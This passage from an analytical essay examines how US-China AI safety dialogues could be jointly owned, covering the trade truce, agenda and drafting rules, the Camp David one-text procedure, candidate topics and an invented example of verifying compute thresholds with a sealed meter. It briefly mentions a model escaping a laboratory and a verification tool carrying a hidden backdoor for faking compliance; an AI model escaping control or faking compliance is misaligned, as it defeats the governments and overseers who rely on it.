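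The argument that the talks changed nothing rests on American statements. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He added that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", and that Washington had curtailed remote access.

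Bessent was careful to separate this from the military understanding, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". He may well have meant it, but he had also presented American superiority as a safety measure, which is hard to distinguish from containment when seen from Beijing. The claim about effect doesn't depend on a hidden motive, because the American co-chair says openly that China should stay behind.

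His frankness may even help Chinese officials a little in judging American motives. They no longer have to guess whether Washington wants to stay ahead, and can ask only whether a particular proposal serves that aim. A channel for reporting AI incidents mostly doesn't serve it, because if a model escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco, both governments would want to know, regardless of which had more chips. Joint ownership of the talks seems able to support this kind of cooperation without making the participants less suspicious of each other.

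On the uptake scale, both governments have attended, and their matching September lists amount to signing. The nuclear statement comes closest to the third step because China published a commitment it hadn't made before, although it did so in an account of a joint meeting. A Chinese military regulation with the same content would be stronger evidence. Xi's remark in Shenzhen about human control doesn't qualify because he had said it before.

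Nothing has reached the top of the scale. One obvious way to get there would be for a government to use the incident channel to report a dangerous failure in one of its own laboratories, since the report would embarrass that government and give its rival information. Neither government is known to have done so.

### How much the trade truce explains

AI was seventh of the eight results on China's September list, between drug enforcement and a loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The others included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and an extension of the trade arrangements reached in Kuala Lumpur in 2025. The two militaries also promised a memorandum on crisis communication. The design of the AI talks is unlikely to explain the improvement in relations on AI, since relations improved on so many other subjects at the same time.

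The timing of the talks supports this. Geneva followed a friendly summit near San Francisco, and the New York session followed one in Beijing. The two governments could have convened talks jointly at any time during the long gap between the sessions, but they did so only when their presidents wanted to.

The Kuala Lumpur arrangements eased the effects China had complained about. In autumn 2025, Washington extended its Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed firms, and Beijing responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Each side then suspended its measure for a year. China got this relief because it could harm American manufacturers, and no shared agenda on AI safety has yet won it a comparable concession.

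Joint ownership can plausibly explain the content of the talks. Both sides kept to topics they could defend at home, and the published agreement includes no foreign inspection and no cap that would freeze the American lead. A Western draft might have included either. A neutral host could also have left them out, as the UN did, but it could not have set up a line of communication between the two governments without their participation.

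The truce may soon provide a better test. According to BigGo Finance, it expires in January 2027, and AsiaOne's report suggests its future may depend on a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses and officials still meet to define a serious AI incident, the leaders' interest in trade can no longer explain the meetings. If the AI dialogue lapses along with the tariff cuts, the two governments probably kept it mainly as part of the deal.

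## Which rules would make ownership joint in practice?

A Chinese co-chair can open a meeting and sign its statement without having decided anything in between. One way to tell whether she shares control is what she could do, short of resigning, if she disagreed with her Western colleague. She shares it if she could add a topic he dislikes, invite someone he would have left out, hold back a sentence until it reads properly in Chinese, and have her own staff follow up afterwards.

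On 31 October 2023, the same day as the first IDAIS statement, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which advised organisers of such dialogues. It recommended conduct and funding that favour neither country, and a relatively neutral location such as Singapore or Switzerland. It also recommended giving participants a sense of "co-creating" by letting them shape the results, even when the organisers brought their own proposals. Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum.

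This is sensible advice, but it leaves the organiser in charge, because the organiser chooses the subject and the guests before participants start co-creating. The summary of best practices doesn't suggest that Chinese and Western organisers make those choices together.

Guest and colleagues also recommend not disclosing who said what, partly so that a good proposal doesn't become controversial because of its source. This protects against reactive devaluation, but it also hides whether the Chinese side could have said no, which is the best evidence of joint control. A dialogue could keep speakers' names private and still publish its rules, the names of its drafters, and the number of topics each side blocked.

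### A rule for each part of agenda control

Each side could have the right to propose the same number of topics and to block the other's. Fort (2024) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that the two main technical standards bodies, ISO and IEC, already work this way in part, responding to proposals that members make and approve rather than setting their own agendas. The drawback of a right to block is that the programme would be shorter and more cautious.

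Each side could fill half the seats from its own list, and neither could strike names from the other's. The organisers could then no longer pick people for being constructive, which Guest and colleagues advise doing. One side might send a hard-liner, or someone whose job is to report on the others. But a hard-liner who goes home with a favourable account is more valuable than another participant who already believed in the dialogue.

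Both sides should have to approve invitees from other countries, because few of them would look neutral to Beijing. Of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, Guest and colleagues count all but the US, China and India as clear American allies.

Two people could share the drafting, one writing in Chinese and the other in English from the first outline. Neither text would be final until both drafters had approved both versions. This would prevent slips like those in the London statement, but the drafters would have to argue about words. The Chinese *anquan* means both safety and security, so a dialogue on "AI safety" can have a wider subject in Chinese than in English. Guest and colleagues suggest writing a shared glossary, an approach that seems to have helped American and Chinese experts cooperate on nuclear security. All this takes time, and it can undo agreements that were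 possible only because a phrase means something different in each language.

The secretariat could have a co-director from each side, with equal access to the files and no power to circulate a document alone. It would need to be permanent, so that its Chinese half didn't change with the host city. This rule has the greatest drawbacks, because it duplicates salaries, slows every reply and gives American critics a Chinese institution to object to. Even the Vienna institute, which combined joint control with a neutral location, needed a fund that its director could spend without a Soviet countersignature.

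### When each side can say no

The political scientist William Zartman describes negotiation as making a decision when the only rule, if there is one, is unanimity (in Bendahmane and McDonald, *International Negotiation*, 1984, a volume from a US State Department conference). Rivals can therefore veto any agreement, even without a written rule. A veto over topics goes further because it can stop a discussion before either side learns anything from it.

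Suppose the Western side wants to discuss how to verify the use of large computing clusters, and the Chinese side wants to discuss chip controls. The invented numbers below show how much each side thinks it would gain or lose.

| Programme | Western side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | +3 | −1 |
| Chip controls only | −1 | +3 |
| Both | +2 | +2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Each co-chair would block the other's topic if they considered the two separately, but both gain if they consider them as a package. This works only because each side wants its own topic more than it dislikes the other's. If the Chinese side expected to gain 3 from its own topic but lose 4 from discussing verification, the package would leave it 1 worse off and it would still refuse.

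Packages also let one dispute hold up everything else. From 1973 to 1982 governments negotiated almost the whole law of the sea as a single package, but the United States voted against the result, mainly because of the rules on seabed mining. Packages are harder still in a dialogue between scientists, who can discuss chip controls but can't offer to relax them.

It is simpler for the two sides to take turns choosing each meeting's main topic. Neither can block discussion of the other's topic, though both must still approve any joint text. The side that goes first might get its topic and then skip the second meeting, so the co-chairs should announce both topics before the first. A hawk could also use a turn to embarrass the other side. Alternatively, each side could have one veto per meeting, which it would have to save for the topic it fears most.

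None of this helps much if the two sides mean different things by the topic. Harold Saunders, the Dartmouth participant, had earlier worked on Henry Kissinger's Middle East diplomacy. He recalls in Bendahmane and McDonald that more than a week into the 35-day mission that separated the Israeli and Syrian armies in 1974, Kissinger was still discussing principles and had not proposed any text. Saunders thought that if drafting began too early, arguments about words would obscure the real disagreement. Co-chairs of an AI dialogue would need to settle whether "verification" means checking a promise that both countries have made or finding smuggled chips, or their drafters will end up fighting over it.

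### A draft that belongs to neither side

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, developed the one-text procedure to reduce such fights. A third party writes the only draft. *Overview of the One-Text Procedure* explains that the others only criticize it, saying how and why the current version is unacceptable. The drafter revises the text and asks for more criticism until she thinks she can't improve it further, then asks both sides for a yes or no.

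People find it easier to criticise a draft than to make concessions, and the drafter learns from their criticism what they care about. Neither side has to defend its own draft or respond to one from its rival.

The famous case is the Camp David summit of September 1978. Fisher had suggested the method to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance beforehand, according to Fisher's co-author Bruce Patton in Tablet's *Roger D. Fisher, 1922–2012*. President Jimmy Carter first hoped that Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel would simply talk to each other, but his adviser William Quandt, quoted in The Cairo Review's *Witnesses of Peace*, says this failed within a day. Israel's attorney general then suggested that the Americans write a draft, and the leaders signed after 23 drafts.

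The order in which the parties saw the drafts mattered. The U.S. State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings* records that Carter's team gave its paper to the Israelis first, on 10 September, and argued over it with them until three in the morning. Carter took Sadat through a revised version later that day. By evening the Egyptian delegation saw the paper as a retreat from earlier American positions. On 13 September Carter spent nearly nine hours, and more time after dinner, redrafting with one Israeli and one Egyptian, so by then both parties were helping to write the text as well as criticising it.

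The procedure also weakened the text. Quandt writes in The Cairo Review's *Reflections on Camp David at 40* that early drafts based any settlement on the exchange of occupied land for peace set out in UN Resolution 242. After Israel objected, the final version made the resolution a basis for negotiations but not necessarily for an agreement. Quandt now thinks the Americans should have published only the Egyptian-Israeli part and a general commitment to a wider peace, instead of disguising the disagreement.

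Camp David doesn't prove that the method works on its own. An American adviser at the failed 2000 summit, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, credits Carter's success to leaders in a hurry, an achievable agreement and a strong mediator. Carter was also a powerful host with his own aims, whereas a drafter for an AI dialogue would have little power over anyone.

That weakness may be an advantage for joint owners. They can choose the topic and the guests, hire the drafter by agreement, and keep the right to dismiss her and reject her text. She controls the wording between rounds of criticism but never the agenda. A neutral host like Singapore, by contrast, usually provides the drafting team and decides what it writes about. Camp David suggests two further rules for the drafter. She should send every version to both sides at the same time, in both languages, and she should tell both which criticisms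 she accepted.

### Which topics to begin with

Two papers help show what joint owners could put on a first programme. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars. It excludes international declarations, so the documents it compares were written mainly for domestic readers.

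They found strong agreement that AI should be reliable, that users should know how it works, that AI can itself improve safety, and that officials should consult companies and experts. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, testing, and the licensing or registration of models. It was weak on "input controls", or limits on the computing power or data that go into AI. This is unsurprising, since American export controls are a limit of this kind.

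Moderate agreement can hide large differences. China and the United States both want developers to test models, but CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's research body, listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, while American officials were asking how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A Chinese standards committee included chemical and biological weapons in one draft but later removed them.

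The American half of the comparison is also dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force.

Working together on a topic can be risky even when both sides have an interest in it. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined whether joint research would make AI more powerful in general, help the rival in particular, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm. They judged verification methods and shared protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and model evaluations, but didn't rule out the latter two.

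| Topic | Agreement in the documents | Difficulty of technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Moderate | Higher |
| Marking AI-generated content | Moderate | Lower |
| Standards for reporting AI incidents | Not rated separately | Lower |
| Verifying the use of computing power | Weak on input controls in general | Lower |

Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon may require knowledge that governments keep secret. Proving how much computing power a developer used probably wouldn't improve anyone's AI. Incident standards look like the easiest place to start, and Fort independently suggests incident response as a topic for American and Chinese standards work. Verification would be a better test of joint ownership because it is politically awkward even though it is technically feasible.

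Neither paper lists an author affiliated with a Chinese institution, and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum helped lead both. Before agreeing to start from this list, a Chinese co-chair could reasonably ask a Chinese team to make its own.

### One item under three sets of rules

This example is invented, though it borrows details from real dialogues. The item begins as one sentence: "Each country should be able to verify that no computing cluster in the other is training a model above an agreed size."

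The agreed size matters a great deal. The Biden order used a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage 40% of that in practice, so a run of that size would occupy 30,000 chips for roughly three months. The same run would take more than ten years on about 760 chips, the threshold in Washington's November rule on remote access.

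Under joint ownership with paired drafters, the American co-chair proposes the item, and the Chinese co-chair accepts it in exchange for a session on how chip controls affect safety research. A suspicious Chinese reader sees that Guest and colleagues had already listed the idea for such dialogues in 2023, but also that the Chinese chair could have blocked it and got something in return. A suspicious American reader sees scientists bargaining over export controls they have no authority to change. The item could easily fail here, since either chair can refuse the exchange.

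If the Chinese guest list includes a Huawei engineer, American readers see a sanctioned company learning how American data centres work. If lawyers keep the engineer out, Chinese readers see the US using its Entity List to decide who may speak, and nobody in the room can say whether the method under discussion would work on Chinese chips.

The drafters then disagree about which Chinese verb to use for "verify". In Chinese arms control, *hecha* means verification and suggests inspectors, while *yanzheng* means confirming a technical result. They settle on *yanzheng* because the English word can mean either, which weakens the commitment without changing the English text. The American reader thinks China has promised inspections, while the Chinese reader thinks the English text could later be used to justify them.

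Afterwards, the two co-directors look for a data centre in each country to host a trial. Either government can stop the trial by not answering letters, and readers on each side will blame the other.

Under neutral hosting, Singapore puts the item on its own programme as research on monitoring hardware. The Chinese reader sees no American sponsor but wonders who advised the host, and remembers Singapore's 2025 text about tracking illegal chips. The American reader sees a host that wants good relations with Beijing. Singapore could then drop the item without giving either side a reason.

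It can invite the Huawei engineer and American engineers without asking either government. The American reader still objects to Huawei, and the Chinese reader notices which American companies came, but neither can accuse the other's government of choosing the guests. If the companies send policy staff instead of engineers, the discussion will stay general.

About 100 experts then comment on the draft. The host wants as many of them as possible to support it, so the sentence becomes "Researchers should explore ways to monitor computing hardware while protecting confidential information." Neither reader objects much, because the sentence doesn't require any country to verify anything. The next edition may keep the heading, but nobody in Washington or Beijing has agreed to arrange a trial. This relieves the Chinese reader but convinces the American that the meeting was a waste of time.

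**Joint owners with a neutral drafter.** The co-chairs exchange the same topics and use the same guest lists, so the early objections and chances to drop the item do not change. They jointly hire a Swiss engineer who has worked on nuclear inspections, with an assistant who writes Chinese, so the Chinese reader sees a first draft with no American author. The American reader notices that Beijing's co-chair can dismiss the engineer and has to be reminded that the American co-chair has the same power.

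The engineer starts by asking what each side fears. Fisher, in Bendahmane and McDonald, recommends a worksheet showing how the other side sees its choice. His example was Moscow's decision in 1983 on whether to leave Afghanistan, where one advantage of refusing was that Moscow could always leave later. A Chinese official would face a similar choice. Agreeing might show Washington where China keeps its chips, while refusing does little harm because China can agree later. The engineer therefore has to make agreeing less dangerous and waiting less attractive.

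Chinese critics of her first draft say inspectors would map Chinese data centres. American critics say inspectors would see how laboratories protect their clusters, and that a jointly built tool could contain a hidden backdoor for faking compliance. Bucknall and colleagues, who describe both American worries, suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly observation planes over one another using only certified sensors of limited resolution.

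Her second draft uses both ideas. It replaces the inspectors with a sealed meter that reports only whether a cluster has passed the threshold, and it makes the meter's code public. The Chinese reader can see that she removed the inspectors in response to Chinese criticism, but the American reader calls the change a concession.

The text can keep shrinking in later rounds, because the easiest way to satisfy critics is to delete whatever they criticised. The co-chairs could guard against this by agreeing beforehand that the final version must state what the meter measures, who reads it, and what happens if it stops working. If the engineer can't get both sides to accept these points, she says so and the co-chairs publish the disagreement.

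A joint secretariat would still have to arrange the trial. The trial could begin with a small cluster in Switzerland, which would reveal nothing about either country's data centres. The Chinese and American readers would each want an engineer from their own country present when the meter is sealed. Even if both governments praised the trial, they might never install a meter at home.

The engineer also can't choose the threshold for the co-chairs, who would have to agree on it themselves and defend it at home. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would put the meters mainly in the largest clusters, most of which are American, while a threshold of 760 chips would cover far more of China's clusters.
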